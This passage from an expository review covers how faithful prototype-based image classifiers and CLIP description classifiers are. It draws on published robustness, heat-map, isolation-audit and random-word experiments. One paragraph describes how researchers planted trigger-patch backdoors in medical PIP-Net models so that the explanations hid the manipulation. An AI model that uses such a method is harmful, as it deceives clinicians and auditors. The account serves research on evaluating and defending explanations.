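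| Encoder | Training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack | Photographs where a match could be moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

The matches became much harder to move, but accuracy fell by about 20 points, a loss few people would accept in a bird classifier.

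The remedy for compression reduced accuracy less. During training, every photograph had a 50% chance of being compressed, so compression no longer indicated the species. Scores changed less erratically, though the problem did not disappear. Hoffmann and colleagues describe reduced accuracy as a drawback of their countermeasures, but the size of the reduction depends on the comparison. The new networks were about 5 to 6 points less accurate than the ones that could exploit the artifacts, but at most 2 points less accurate on uncompressed images than networks trained on clean photographs. Most of the apparent loss came from no longer being able to use compression to identify the species. Someone must suspect compression before they can apply the remedy.

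Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are useful. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) interprets these results the same way and cites mathematical guarantees of robustness for nearest-prototype classifiers, which give an input the label of its closest prototype. If a vector lies at distance 1 from the closest correct prototype and 3 from the closest wrong one, moving it by less than 1 cannot change the answer. The safe distance is half the difference between these two distances.

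This guarantee applies to the latent space, but an encoder can turn a tiny change in the image into a large move there. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) therefore try to limit how much the encoder stretches distances. If it never stretches them by more than a factor L around an image, a safe distance of r in the latent space becomes a safe distance of r/L in the image. With r = 1 and L = 10, any change to the image smaller than 0.1 is safe.

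The training method adds random noise to each image and penalizes the encoder if the vectors for the original and noisy images are too far apart. The table shows results for a classifier with one whole-image prototype per class. The last two columns give the average size of the change a strong attack needed to alter the classifier's answer.

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard encoder | Accuracy, constrained encoder | Change needed, standard | Change needed, constrained |
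|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.8% | 98.1% | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 79.2% | 76.5% | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette (objects) | 76.4% | 67.2% | 0.387 | 0.414 |

The method works well on digits but does little against this attack on color photographs, although it did better on CIFAR-10 against projected gradient descent. The guarantee also fails in practice, because the trained encoder exceeded the intended limit on 25% of the sampled pairs for MNIST and 95% for CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues conclude that robustness on the two photographic datasets is "still insufficient for true interpretability", since even their strongest attacks on those datasets would probably not change a person's answer.

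*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) has more encouraging results. It combines prototypes with adversarial training and reports higher accuracy than other defenses on CIFAR-100, with and without attacks. But accuracy under attack does not fully test an explanation, since the birds whose heads were matched to their stomachs all counted as correct predictions.

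### Measuring stability

A measure of stability has to look at the explanation itself, and Elhadri and colleagues found no agreement on how to evaluate explanations of this kind. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, propose a set of nine scores called ProtoScore, two of which concern stability. For the first, continuity, they add random noise to every input, with a standard deviation of 5% of the typical range of values. They find the closest prototype before and after, and compute

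continuity = exp(−average distance between the two prototypes)

The score is 1 if every input keeps the same closest prototype after a small change. On a dataset of heartbeat recordings, ten models built with two methods scored between 0.83 and 1.00.

These numbers are reassuring about random noise, but the test could miss both failures in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. It records only which prototype is closest, so the score would not change if a match moved from head to stomach. A hidden compression cue would probably survive the noise as well. The score also depends on the scale of the latent space. If 10% of inputs switch between prototypes that are 2 apart, continuity is 0.82. Halving every distance raises it to 0.90, even though the same inputs switch.

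The second score, consistency, compares prototypes across training runs. Monke and colleagues train more models under the same conditions, translate the new models' prototypes into the first model's latent space and apply the same exponential to the average distance. The ten heartbeat models scored between 0.28 and 0.60. Taken at face value, the published formulas imply that with these scores, a prototype's counterpart in another run was, on average, farther away than the other prototypes in its own model. So the pictures users see may depend heavily on the random starting point of training, even if they hardly change when the input is slightly noisy.

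### When the picture hides the reason

A picture can also mislead when visual and latent similarity agree. García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from all other digits. Like the early digit model of Li and colleagues, it has a decoder that turns prototypes into pictures. The final version, with four fixed prototypes, classified 99.83% of the test images correctly. One prototype looks like a clear "0", and the twelve test images closest to it are all zeros. Yet when the researchers converted this prototype's weights to percentages, 66% went to the class "other digits".

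The network still classified those twelve zeros correctly, presumably because the other three terms outweighed this one. A reader needs the weights to see what happened, and would guess the wrong direction from the picture alone. ProtoPNet is less prone to this reversal because each prototype starts with a positive weight for its own species.

In a related but more troubling experiment on all ten digits, García-Cuesta and colleagues replaced the learned prototypes with random vectors, kept those fixed and trained the rest of the network. Accuracy was comparable, and the decoded prototypes were sharp. Training had adapted the encoder and decoder to the random vectors, so a sharp image is weak evidence that a prototype captured anything in particular. The researchers call for training constraints or audits that check whether a prototype's appearance agrees with its effect.

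Someone with access to training can produce a mismatch on purpose. Baniecki and Biecek planted backdoors in PIP-Net models that classify skin lesions and bone X-rays. A backdoor makes a network change its answer whenever the input contains a trigger, in this case a small patch in a corner of the image. They fine-tuned the network on copies of images with the trigger added and the label reversed, using a penalty to keep each copy's latent representation close to that of the original image. The trigger then changed between 75% and 91% of predictions, depending on the encoder and dataset. In the most successful case, accuracy on skin images without the trigger fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%.

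PIP-Net's answer is still a weighted sum of prototype scores, so at least one score must change when the answer does. The attack makes this change look legitimate. In one example, the explanation shows a single plausible prototype and doesn't highlight the patch in the corner. Looking through the prototypes beforehand doesn't reveal the attack, because the photographs that illustrate them contain no triggers. PIP-Net can also abstain when an image is unfamiliar, but these medical models never abstained on photographs of birds.

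The disguise sometimes failed, and the explanation highlighted the trigger. When it worked, covering the corner and running the network again would usually have restored the original answer, but nobody reading the explanation would have had a reason to try this.

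## Removing the image region that a score points to

Adding faint noise to a photograph of a bird leaves the bird in place, so covering the region that produced a score is a stronger test. The heat map is supposed to show which pixels are in that region. If it marks the wrong ones, an experimenter will cover pixels that did not affect the score, and a reader who trusts the map will misinterpret the sum of scores even though the sum is correct.

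### From a coarse grid to a marked region

ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 map of scores to the size of the photograph by interpolating between cells. ProtoTree, the decision-tree variant, does the same after setting every cell except the best match to zero. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) points out that neither method accounts for how the encoder produced the scores. Both assume that a cell's score came from the pixels at the same position.

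A cell's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect the cell, and it grows with the depth of the encoder. In *This actually looks like that*, Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024) give its size as 427 × 427 pixels for a ResNet-50 encoder. That is larger than the whole photograph, so any pixel could affect any cell. Xu-Darme and colleagues note that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses the result.

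A cell's position need not match the position of its cause. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Keep the Faith* with a two-layer network. The input is a 3 × 3 picture in which only the top-left pixel is on. The first layer copies every value one step down and to the right, which moves the active value to the center. The second layer does the same but keeps only every other cell, which leaves a 2 × 2 grid with its bottom-right cell active. Enlarging that grid to the picture's size marks the bottom-right corner, although the activation came from the top-left pixel.

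The proof shows that the error is possible, but its size in trained networks has to be measured. The error is a greater concern in vision transformers than in convolutional networks. A transformer cuts the photograph into patches and represents each by a vector called a token. In every block of layers, a step called self-attention updates each token with a weighted mix of information from all the others. After one block, the token at the head can already contain information about the bird's tail.

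### Tracing a score back to pixels

Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the enlarged map with two methods that trace a score back through the encoder. The first, smoothed gradients, computes how fast the score changes as each pixel changes, averages the result over noisy copies of the image (ten in this study) and multiplies it by the pixel's value. The second, relevance propagation, works backward from the score, dividing each unit's share among that unit's inputs so that the total stays the same.

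To compare the methods, the researchers masked the pixels that each one ranked highest, up to 2% of the photograph, and recorded what fraction of the original score remained. The table gives the average fraction over all the masked areas, so a lower number means the method found pixels that affected the score more.

| Network and test photographs | Enlarged map | Smoothed gradients | Relevance propagation |
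|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 71.0% | 66.0% | 60.5% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88.0% | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| ProtoTree, uncropped birds | 95.0% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 90.5% | 84.0% | 71.0% |

All four networks used a ResNet-50 encoder. For ProtoTree on birds, masking the pixels marked by the enlarged map barely changed the score. The gap is small for cropped birds, probably because the bird fills most of the picture, so even a random guess would often land on it.

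A misplaced map can also make a sound model look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted how often less than 5% of the marked pixels fell inside the bird's outline. In ProtoTree's test photographs, 51.9% of the matches seemed to be background when located with the enlarged map, but only 0.5% did with relevance propagation. Someone who corrects a network by forbidding the patches its maps display could therefore spend hours forbidding background patches that the network had never used. The two better methods disagree about the true rate, however, since smoothed gradients put it at 14.5%. Relevance propagation did better in the masking test, which favors its lower figure. For ProtoPNet on cropped birds, relevance propagation gave a higher rate, and 8.0% of the matches still looked like background, close to the enlarged map's 8.8%.

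The same experiments suggest that influence is concentrated in a smaller area than the receptive field covers. As the researchers masked more of the prototypes' source photographs, ProtoPNet's average score fell below a fifth of its original value before they had masked 2% of the picture. ProtoTree's average score fell that far once they had masked about 7%.

Wolf and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are pixels and the result is the distance between the image and a prototype. Starting from a blank image, one restores the pixels in some order and notes how much the distance changes when a given pixel is restored. The pixel's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. The values add up exactly to the difference between the full image's distance to the prototype and the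 blank image's distance to it.

Suppose a score is 2 with only the bird's crown visible, 1 with only the bill, 6 with both and 0 with neither. The crown adds 2 points if it is revealed first and 5 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. The bill's is 2.5. But covering the crown of the complete bird would lower the score by 5. A Shapley value averages a region's effect over many partial images, so it need not equal the effect of any single removal.

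A photograph has too many combinations of pixels to try them all, so Wolf and colleagues estimated the averages. They replaced the encoder's layers with versions that process a mean and a variance instead of a single number, so that one pass through the network could replace many passes on random subsets of pixels. They also dropped the logarithm from ProtoPNet's score so that the output would be a weighted sum of distances.

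They evaluated the maps with a deletion measure called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For each prototype, they took its source photograph, where the distance is zero, deleted pixels in order of importance, and measured how far the distance rose. On the bird dataset, the AOPC was −0.000446 for the enlarged maps and −3.72 for the Shapley maps (more negative is better). The improvement was more than a thousandfold in every experiment, including those on dogs and chest X-rays.

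The ratio is so large in large part because of the scale, on which the enlarged maps scored almost exactly zero. If we read the two figures as average squared distances and convert them with ProtoPNet's logarithmic formula, the score falls from 9.2 to 7.5 for the enlarged maps and to 0.2 for the Shapley maps. The Shapley maps are still clearly better, but by a factor of about five, which is easier to reconcile with the moderate differences Xu-Darme and colleagues found.

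The better maps are harder to read than the small rectangle, which came from the drawing method. In the bird examples, the better maps covered the head and body, often with large areas of background, and Wolf and colleagues infer that the prototypes encode most of the picture. This weakens the claim that one part looks like another part.

### Changing only the pixels outside the box

If a score came only from the marked region, changes outside that region should not affect it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this on bird photographs in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They took the prototype with the highest score and drew a rectangle around the most active tenth of its enlarged map. They left every pixel inside the rectangle unchanged and searched for changes outside it that lowered the score, using projected gradient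 descent, the same method Hoffmann and colleagues had used to match heads to stomachs.

They call any resulting change spatial misalignment and measure it by how far the rectangle moves, by what fraction the score falls, and how many prototypes of other species overtake the one under test. In one illustration, the score fell by 75% although the region that supposedly explained it was intact. Of the four prototype networks they compared, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on every measure except the movement of the rectangle, and TesNet was the least. TesNet stayed stable even without its special training penalties, probably because its similarity function projects a patch vector onto the prototype instead of using the distance between them.

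The noise never touches the marked region, so this experiment isolates leakage, which the stomach experiment could not do. But both experiments search for the worst case, and neither shows how much pixels outside the region contributed in the untouched photograph.

Sacha and colleagues also trained networks to make the scores depend less on image content outside the marked region. Their method runs each training image through the network a second time with only that region visible and penalizes differences between the two maps, which adds about 40% to the training time. Covering random rectangles in half of the training images helped further. Both steps made the scores more stable under the test, but the encoder could still mix information from the whole picture.

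### Encoding each region alone

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, apply a blunter intervention to vision transformers. For each explained region, they delete all the other patches' tokens and run the encoder on the region's own tokens, plus a few extra tokens that belong to no patch. Unlike painting a gray rectangle on the photograph, deleting tokens adds no new shape.

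They call the procedure an isolation audit. It first measures accuracy with the network's weights unchanged. It then retrains the last blocks and the final layer under isolation, to find out how much accuracy the design can recover when no region can borrow from the others. These are the results for the 200 bird species, a dataset known as CUB:

| Classifier | Original | Regions encoded alone | Retrained under isolation |
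|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' classifier | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| SOP (sum of parts) | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

Random guessing would give 0.5%, so ProtoViT lost nearly all its accuracy. SOP, which already encodes groups of patches separately, lost little. The ProtoPNet in this table uses a transformer encoder, and the audit doesn't cover the original convolutional version.

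Some of the loss may come from unfamiliar input rather than leakage, because these networks had never processed a handful of tokens on their own. Retraining helps to separate the two causes. PDiscoFormer, which divides the object into a fixed set of discovered parts, recovered nearly all of its accuracy, so its parts contain enough information to identify most birds. ProtoPNet recovered only 12 of the 40 points it had lost.

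The size of the regions also matters. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave ProtoViT larger regions, taken from their own model, its isolated accuracy on birds was 44.8%, still 38 points below the original. They cite this as evidence that the collapse was not an artifact of their procedure. The result also implies that more than half of the collapse occurred because ProtoViT's own regions were too small to identify a species.

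The retrained figures also need caution. On photographs of aircraft, PDiscoFormer rose from 50.6% in its original form to 84.7% after retraining under isolation, and on cars SOP rose from 14.6% to 64.2%. Removing information from a network should not help it that much. The original versions were probably poorly tuned for those datasets, and the retraining could use Tomczyk and colleagues' training settings where those worked better.

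### Conflation and retained evidence

A second pair of measurements works on the pixels. Let eₙ(x) be the evidence that a classifier credits to region n of image x. Let xₙ be the image with every region except n removed, and x₋ₙ the image with only region n removed. Then

cross-part conflation = Σ |eₙ(xₙ) − eₙ(x)| / Σ |eₙ(x)|

retained evidence = Σ |eₙ(x₋ₙ)| / Σ |eₙ(x)|

where both sums run over all regions. Suppose a classifier credits 6 points to a bird's head and 4 to its wing. With the other part removed, the head gets 5 points and the wing 1, so conflation is (1 + 3)/10, or 40%. With its own pixels removed, the head still gets 4 points and the wing 3, so the classifier retains 70% of the evidence. If every part's evidence came only from its own pixels, conflation would be zero.

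Removing a region means replacing its pixels, and each kind of replacement has side effects. A flat patch of the mean color adds an edge, a blurred copy preserves the broad colors, and random noise adds texture. Tomczyk and colleagues used all three on 200 test photographs of birds, so that a result common to all three would be unlikely to depend on the side effects of one.

| Classifier | Conflation, mean color | Retained, mean color | Retained, blur | Retained, noise |
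|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 49.0% | 83.7% | 86.6% | 75.9% |
| ProtoPFormer | 33.9% | 83.7% | 86.0% | 61.6% |
| ProtoViT | 9.8% | 82.5% | 87.5% | 76.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 42.8% | 66.0% | 108.4% | 62.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues' classifier | 20.7% | 85.6% | 96.8% | 80.2% |
| SOP | 1.7% | 11.6% | 20.1% | 11.5% |
| IsoPartFormer with full attention | 20.4% | 86.0% | 94.7% | 81.1% |
| IsoPartFormer | 0.0% | 5.9% | 18.8% | 6.2% |

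IsoPartFormer is Tomczyk and colleagues' own model. For the five part- and prototype-based classifiers at the top, 62% to 108% of the evidence credited to a part remained after the experimenters removed that part. A figure above 100% means that the evidence grew. ProtoViT has high retention and low conflation, possibly because its regions are so small that removing all the others leaves most of the photograph in place.

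Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that the remaining evidence must come from the rest of the image. For any one of these classifiers, it could instead come from the similarity score itself, because some scores are high for almost any input. If a blank patch scored 5 against a prototype and the bird's head scored 6, a classifier would retain 83% of the evidence without any leakage. The comparison in the last two rows is more convincing because the two models share a design and differ in whether attention can cross between parts. Blocking attention between parts reduced retained evidence from 86.0% to 5.9%.

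### A classifier made of isolated parts

IsoPartFormer first separates the object from its background and divides it into six parts, without human labels. It learns to divide the object so that each part covers roughly the same area of every bird. The encoder, a large pretrained transformer with 40 blocks, then processes each part's tokens separately. It also shifts the tokens' position codes so that the part's center is at the center of the grid, as if the part were a separate small picture.

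Isolating the parts removes useful information about how they go together, such as a dark head above a pale breast. To recover some of it, the model also computes a vector for each of the 15 pairs of parts. The two parts in a pair pass separately through the first 36 blocks and together through the last four. The model assigns their joint contribution to the pair and leaves each part's own term unchanged.

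For every class, the model has one learned prototype per part and one per pair. The terms for a class are

part term = s × w × (cos(part, prototype) − 1)

pair term = (s′ / number of pairs) × (cos(pair, prototype) − 1)

where s and s′ are learned scales, w is the share of the object's area that the part covers, and cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A perfect match therefore scores zero and every mismatch costs points. The class total is the sum of all its terms. To explain a prediction, the model subtracts from each term the average of the same term for the three next-best classes. If the head costs the predicted species 1 point and its three rivals 3 points on average, the head contributes 2 points to the lead.

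Tomczyk and colleagues call the model region-faithful, meaning that each term depends only on the pixels that the explanation credits for it. This guarantee assumes that the division into parts is fixed. A separate step finds the boundaries before the parts are isolated, and a part's weight w depends on the size of the whole object. Altering the tail could therefore, in principle, move the boundary of the head or change the head's weight.

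### Predicting the effect of removal

The terms of IsoPartFormer add up exactly to its output, but Tomczyk and colleagues point out that this is true of any model with a linear last layer. They therefore also require that the contribution assigned to a part predict what happens when someone removes that part from the photograph. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the assigned contributions and the actual effects put the parts in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

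Over 200 bird photographs, the correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer, 0.34 for PDiscoFormer, 0.23 for Zhu and colleagues' classifier and 0.17 for ProtoPNet. Using ProtoPNet's scores to guess which region mattered most would have worked only slightly better than chance, even though every score counted toward the total.

IsoPartFormer's lead was narrower on a related measure. When the experimenters deleted regions in order of claimed importance, the gain over a random order was 15.7 points for IsoPartFormer, 12.0 for PDiscoFormer and 10.7 for ProtoPNet. So the other classifiers' explanations contain some information about which regions matter, even if they order individual regions badly.

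Differences in the number and size of regions complicate any comparison between designs. Large parts have large effects, which are easier to rank, and IsoPartFormer's formula already gives larger parts more weight. Versions of the same model provide a cleaner test:

| Version of the model | Accuracy on birds | Conflation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, encoder unchanged | 89.9% | 8.2% | 0.53 |
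| Isolated parts, encoder unchanged | 89.2% | 0.0% | 0.85 |
| Finished model: refined parts, pairs, last blocks retrained | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.90 |
| Full attention, last blocks retrained | 92.6% | 20.4% | 0.31 |

The finished model scored 0.90 in this comparison and 0.94 in the main one. Isolation raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.85. Size cannot explain the rise, because the first two versions use the same parts. The last row is the most troubling for ordinary prototype networks. Retraining with full attention gave the highest accuracy and the least predictive explanation, presumably because the training rewarded each part for taking in information from the rest of the bird.

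Low leakage alone did not ensure a high rank correlation. SOP had a conflation of only 1.7%, but its rank correlation was 0.04. It selects groups of patches separately for each image, so deleting a region may change the groups, and the old contributions would then be of little use for predicting the new total.

Tomczyk and colleagues also replaced parts in photographs with the same part of an animal or object from another class. The replaced part's term then favored the new class in 57% to 80% of cases on the datasets with fine distinctions, and the original class in at most 0.5%. The other parts' terms changed by no more than 0.044. Swapping leaves no blank patches, so it provides a different kind of evidence for the removal results.

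### What isolation costs

IsoPartFormer was 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points less accurate on birds, aircraft and cars than the same model with full attention. Tomczyk and colleagues nevertheless say that a model can pass the audit without sacrificing accuracy, because IsoPartFormer averaged 94.3% over 11 datasets, compared with 93.7% for the best classifier that leaks. But IsoPartFormer had a much larger encoder than that classifier. With an encoder of the same size, it averaged 93.0%, slightly below the classifier, although it was still more accurate on birds (90.7% compared with 89.2%).

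The work is a new preprint, and the same people designed the audit and the model that does best on it. That model scores zero for conflation because of how they built it. They also chose how to define each rival's regions and evidence, and such choices can greatly change the results, as ProtoViT's jump from 0.7% to 44.8% shows. Other groups can check these choices once the promised code is public. The removal tests used 200 photographs from one dataset, and the only evidence from users is a pilot study with 33 people.

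Isolation also answers only the question of place. It doesn't show which property of the head the encoder responded to.

### Small windows

Leakage is easier to prevent in a convolutional network, because a designer can limit the receptive field. Djoumessi and colleagues did this in Proto-BagNet by replacing ProtoPNet's encoder with one in which each cell depends on a window of 33 × 33 pixels. They used it to find drusen, small fatty deposits under the retina, in eye scans of 496 × 496 pixels. The network has five prototypes for diseased scans and five for healthy ones. It averages each prototype's five best matches, since deposits can appear in several places.

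A marked window now contains every pixel that affected its score, provided that the designer draws the window itself. When Djoumessi and colleagues instead used ProtoPNet's usual method, which enlarges the similarity map and draws a box around the top 5% of its values, even Proto-BagNet's box surrounded the whole retina.

One test of the explanations masked everything except the five best-matching windows for each prototype. The network still separated diseased from healthy scans about as well, with an AUC of 0.9916 against 0.9918 before masking (1 is perfect separation). This is weak evidence for the explanations because it follows almost entirely from the architecture. The visible windows produce the same scores whatever surrounds them, so the output could change only if a masked area or the edge of a mask matched a prototype better. Removing the windows is more informative. Masking the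 ones that matched disease prototypes lowered the predicted probability of drusen in diseased scans by 0.42 on average.

There is also evidence that the windows contain relevant parts of the scans. An ophthalmologist marked the deposits in 40 test scans, and 84% of the windows that matched disease prototypes included at least one. This came with some loss of accuracy, as the model classified 96.8% of the 498 test scans correctly (about 16 mistakes), compared with 99.8% for ProtoPNet (about one mistake).

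This design suits drusen because they fit inside a window, but many objects are too large. In a later comparison, a related network without prototypes, which classifies photographs from windows of 17 × 17 pixels, identified the breed of 62.3% of dogs, while an ordinary ResNet-50 identified 87.2%.

### Accounting for every pixel

That comparison comes from *SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model that lets information mix freely and tracks exactly how it mixes. The model represents each class by three support vectors, which are encodings of whole training images. With only three per class, a reader can look at all of these images. The total for a class is the sum of the input's similarities to its three vectors, divided by a constant, plus a fixed bias.

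SIC's encoder uses B-cos layers, in which a unit's output depends on how closely its input x lines up with its weights w:

output = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ × (sign of the cosine)

With w scaled to length 1, this equals an ordinary weighted sum with weights |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹ × w. Stacking such layers gives another weighted sum, so for any particular image the whole network reduces to f(x) = W(x)x. Multiplying each pixel by its weight in W(x) gives that pixel's contribution to the class's similarity total, and the contributions add up exactly to that total.

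In a supplement to the paper, Wolf, Kavak and colleagues prove that these contributions satisfy six formal requirements for a faithful explanation, including that they add up to the output. The proofs treat W(x) as fixed, which is correct for describing one calculation. But removing a pixel also changes W(x), so the resulting fall in the output may not equal that pixel's contribution. For example, a single unit with B = 2 (the value SIC uses), weights 0.6 and 0.8, and inputs 3 and 4 has an output of 5, with contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. Setting the first input to zero reduces the output to 2.56, a fall of 2.44, although that input's contribution was 1.8.

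Experiments on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, show how inaccurate such accounts are. Because the birds are renderings, an experimenter can delete a beak without leaving a gray patch. One of the benchmark's measures tests whether removing the parts given the most credit lowers the model's confidence most. SIC scored 0.72 out of 1, the small-window network 0.76 and ProtoPNet 0.24. ProtoPNet had a convolutional encoder here, so its scores seem to be poor predictors of the effect of removal even without self-attention.

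SIC's accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks on everyday objects and chest X-rays, and 3.7 points lower on dog breeds. Its maps can also expose odd references. In a model trained on everyday objects, one support vector for "person" drew heavily on two ceiling lights. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to detect eyes. The map locates the lights, but this explanation would need a separate test, such as one using photographs of people with their eyes closed.

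## Replacing the reference descriptions with random words

A cropped photograph of a bird's head doesn't show which property of the head produced a score. A written reference such as "has a hooked beak" seems to solve this problem by naming the property. Text is also easy to replace, so researchers have tested such references by substituting nonsense.

### Classifying with descriptions

CLIP is a model with one encoder for pictures and one for text. Its developers trained the encoders to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To classify a photograph, a program encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a hen" for every class and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the photograph's vector.

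Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, replaced each class's single phrase with a list. They asked the language model GPT-3 which visual features distinguish the class in a photo, and joined each answer to the class name, as in "hen, which has a beak". The name gives the description a context, since a mouse's long tail is shorter than an elephant's short one. The score of class c for image x is an average,

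s(c, x) = (φ(d₁, x) + … + φ(dₙ, x)) / n

where d₁ to dₙ are the prompts for the class and φ is CLIP's similarity between a prompt and the image.

A user can print the similarity for each description and see which ones match the image best. Menon and Vondrick call the classifier "explainable by construction" and write that we can know it labeled an image a tiger because it "saw its stripes rather than its tail". Using descriptions also raised accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 58.5% with names alone to 63.0%.

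The score is exactly the average of its terms, but every prompt contains the class name, so a high similarity for "hen, which has a beak" may come from the word "hen". If φ is the dot product of two vectors of length 1, the score also equals the dot product of the image's vector with the mean of the class's text vectors. The classifier in effect compares the image with one vector per class.

### The random-word test

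Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, kept the class names and replaced the descriptions with random words ("foot loud") or random characters ("jmhj, !J#m"). They used 30 of these per class and repeated the experiment with seven random seeds on eleven datasets. The random text keeps the form of the descriptions but removes their meaning, which is the supposed source of their benefit.

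| Dataset | Name only | Name and GPT-3 descriptions | Name and random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects) | 62.0% | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| CUB (birds) | 51.3% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 40.8% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Oxford Pets | 85.1% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Flowers | 62.9% | 64.0% | 66.3% |
| Aircraft | 25.0% | 26.9% | 25.7% |
| Cars | 58.5% | 57.1% | 58.9% |
| **Average of all eleven** | **55.0%** | **56.1%** | **56.3%** |

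Random text did as well as real descriptions on average. With two other versions of CLIP, however, tested on eight of the datasets, real descriptions were ahead by 0.2 and 0.6 points. On ImageNet, the descriptions add only 1.1 points, much less than Menon and Vondrick reported, because Roth and colleagues began all their prompts with "a photo of a". That phrase alone brings the name-only classifier to 62.0%.

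Roth and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging. The vector for a single phrase depends partly on arbitrary details of its wording, and averaging over many variations on the same name cancels out some of the effects of those details. Accuracy didn't improve when they added random noise directly to the text vectors, so not every kind of variation helps.

There was more random text than there were descriptions to replace, but a second control used equal numbers. Roth and colleagues drew one random set of GPT-3's descriptions, as large as the average class's list, and gave the same set to every class. A shared list contains no information about what distinguishes a hen from a waffle. Over eight datasets, average accuracy was 58.2% with the shared list, 58.6% with each class's own descriptions and 57.3% with the name alone. About two thirds of the gain over the name alone therefore remained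 when the descriptions no longer described their class.

### What the test leaves open

These results show that a rise in accuracy is not evidence that the classifier used the descriptions' meaning. Descriptions can still matter, however. When Roth and colleagues swapped whole lists between classes, so that each class had a consistently wrong description, average accuracy over the eight datasets fell to 55.0%, lower than with the class name alone. On satellite images, it fell from 43.3% to 33.6%.

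For birds, accuracy was 52.5% whether each species was paired with its own descriptions or another species'. The lists may have been too alike, or CLIP may not have been able to use the details. Either way, the classifier's accuracy doesn't support interpreting its scores as evidence that "it recognized the red crown."

Real descriptions also changed more individual predictions than random text did, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, even on datasets where random text had the higher accuracy. These changes can offset each other, so average accuracy can stay the same even when many predictions change.

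Descriptions can also supply information that the name lacks. The word game Wordle became popular after CLIP's training, so Menon and Vondrick added five pictures of it to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. CLIP's top ten results for the name included none of them, but it found all five using GPT-3's descriptions. Five pictures make a small test, but random characters would be very unlikely to produce the same result.

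Roth and colleagues also added a general category to each prompt, as in "a photo of a food: a waffle", which raised CLIP's average accuracy over eight datasets from 57.3% to 59.0%. As a control, they swapped the categories between datasets. The correct category generally worked best. For satellite images, however, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 48.9% with "land use" and to 47.8% with "food", so most of that improvement evidently didn't depend on the category being correct.

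### Using the class name only once

If averaging over many versions of the name causes the gain, one remedy is to use the name only once. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2024) does this and leaves the name out of the descriptions. It also replaces the language model's assignment of descriptions to classes with its own. For each photograph, the program uses the class names to find the three most likely classes, then gives each one the five descriptions that matched it better than the other two on a small set of labeled images.

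They ran the same selection on a random pool in place of GPT-3's descriptions, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the descriptions' content from the effect of choosing them with labeled images:

| Dataset | Name only | Descriptions as GPT-3 assigned them | Selected from GPT-3's descriptions | Selected from a random pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.7% | 51.8% | 53.8% | 52.3% |
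| Flowers | 62.8% | 63.0% | 66.4% | 66.1% |
| Satellite images | 40.9% | 43.3% | 49.9% | 40.8% |
| Textures | 43.1% | 43.1% | 47.2% | 44.7% |
| ImageNet | 61.9% | 62.0% | 62.6% | 62.2% |

On satellite images, the selected descriptions added nine points and the random pool added nothing, which is good evidence that content mattered. On flowers, the random pool produced nearly the whole gain. A meaningless string still has a vector, which can happen to lie closer to one flower than to another, and labeled images can be used to find such strings. Ma and colleagues conclude that descriptions help if the selection is right, but their control supports this much better for some datasets than for others.

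They also gave the name a weight of zero, this time with descriptions from the language model Llama 3. On birds, the selected descriptions then scored 41.5%, compared with 3.5% for Llama 3's own assignments and 0.4% for random ones. This gap is misleading because the name had already narrowed the choice to three candidates for the selected descriptions. The random assignments scored about the same as guessing among all 200 species, so their choice evidently wasn't narrowed. The first of the three candidates is right 51.7% of the time, so guessing among the three would be right at least 17% of the time, and always choosing the first would have beaten the selected descriptions.

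### Taking the name away completely

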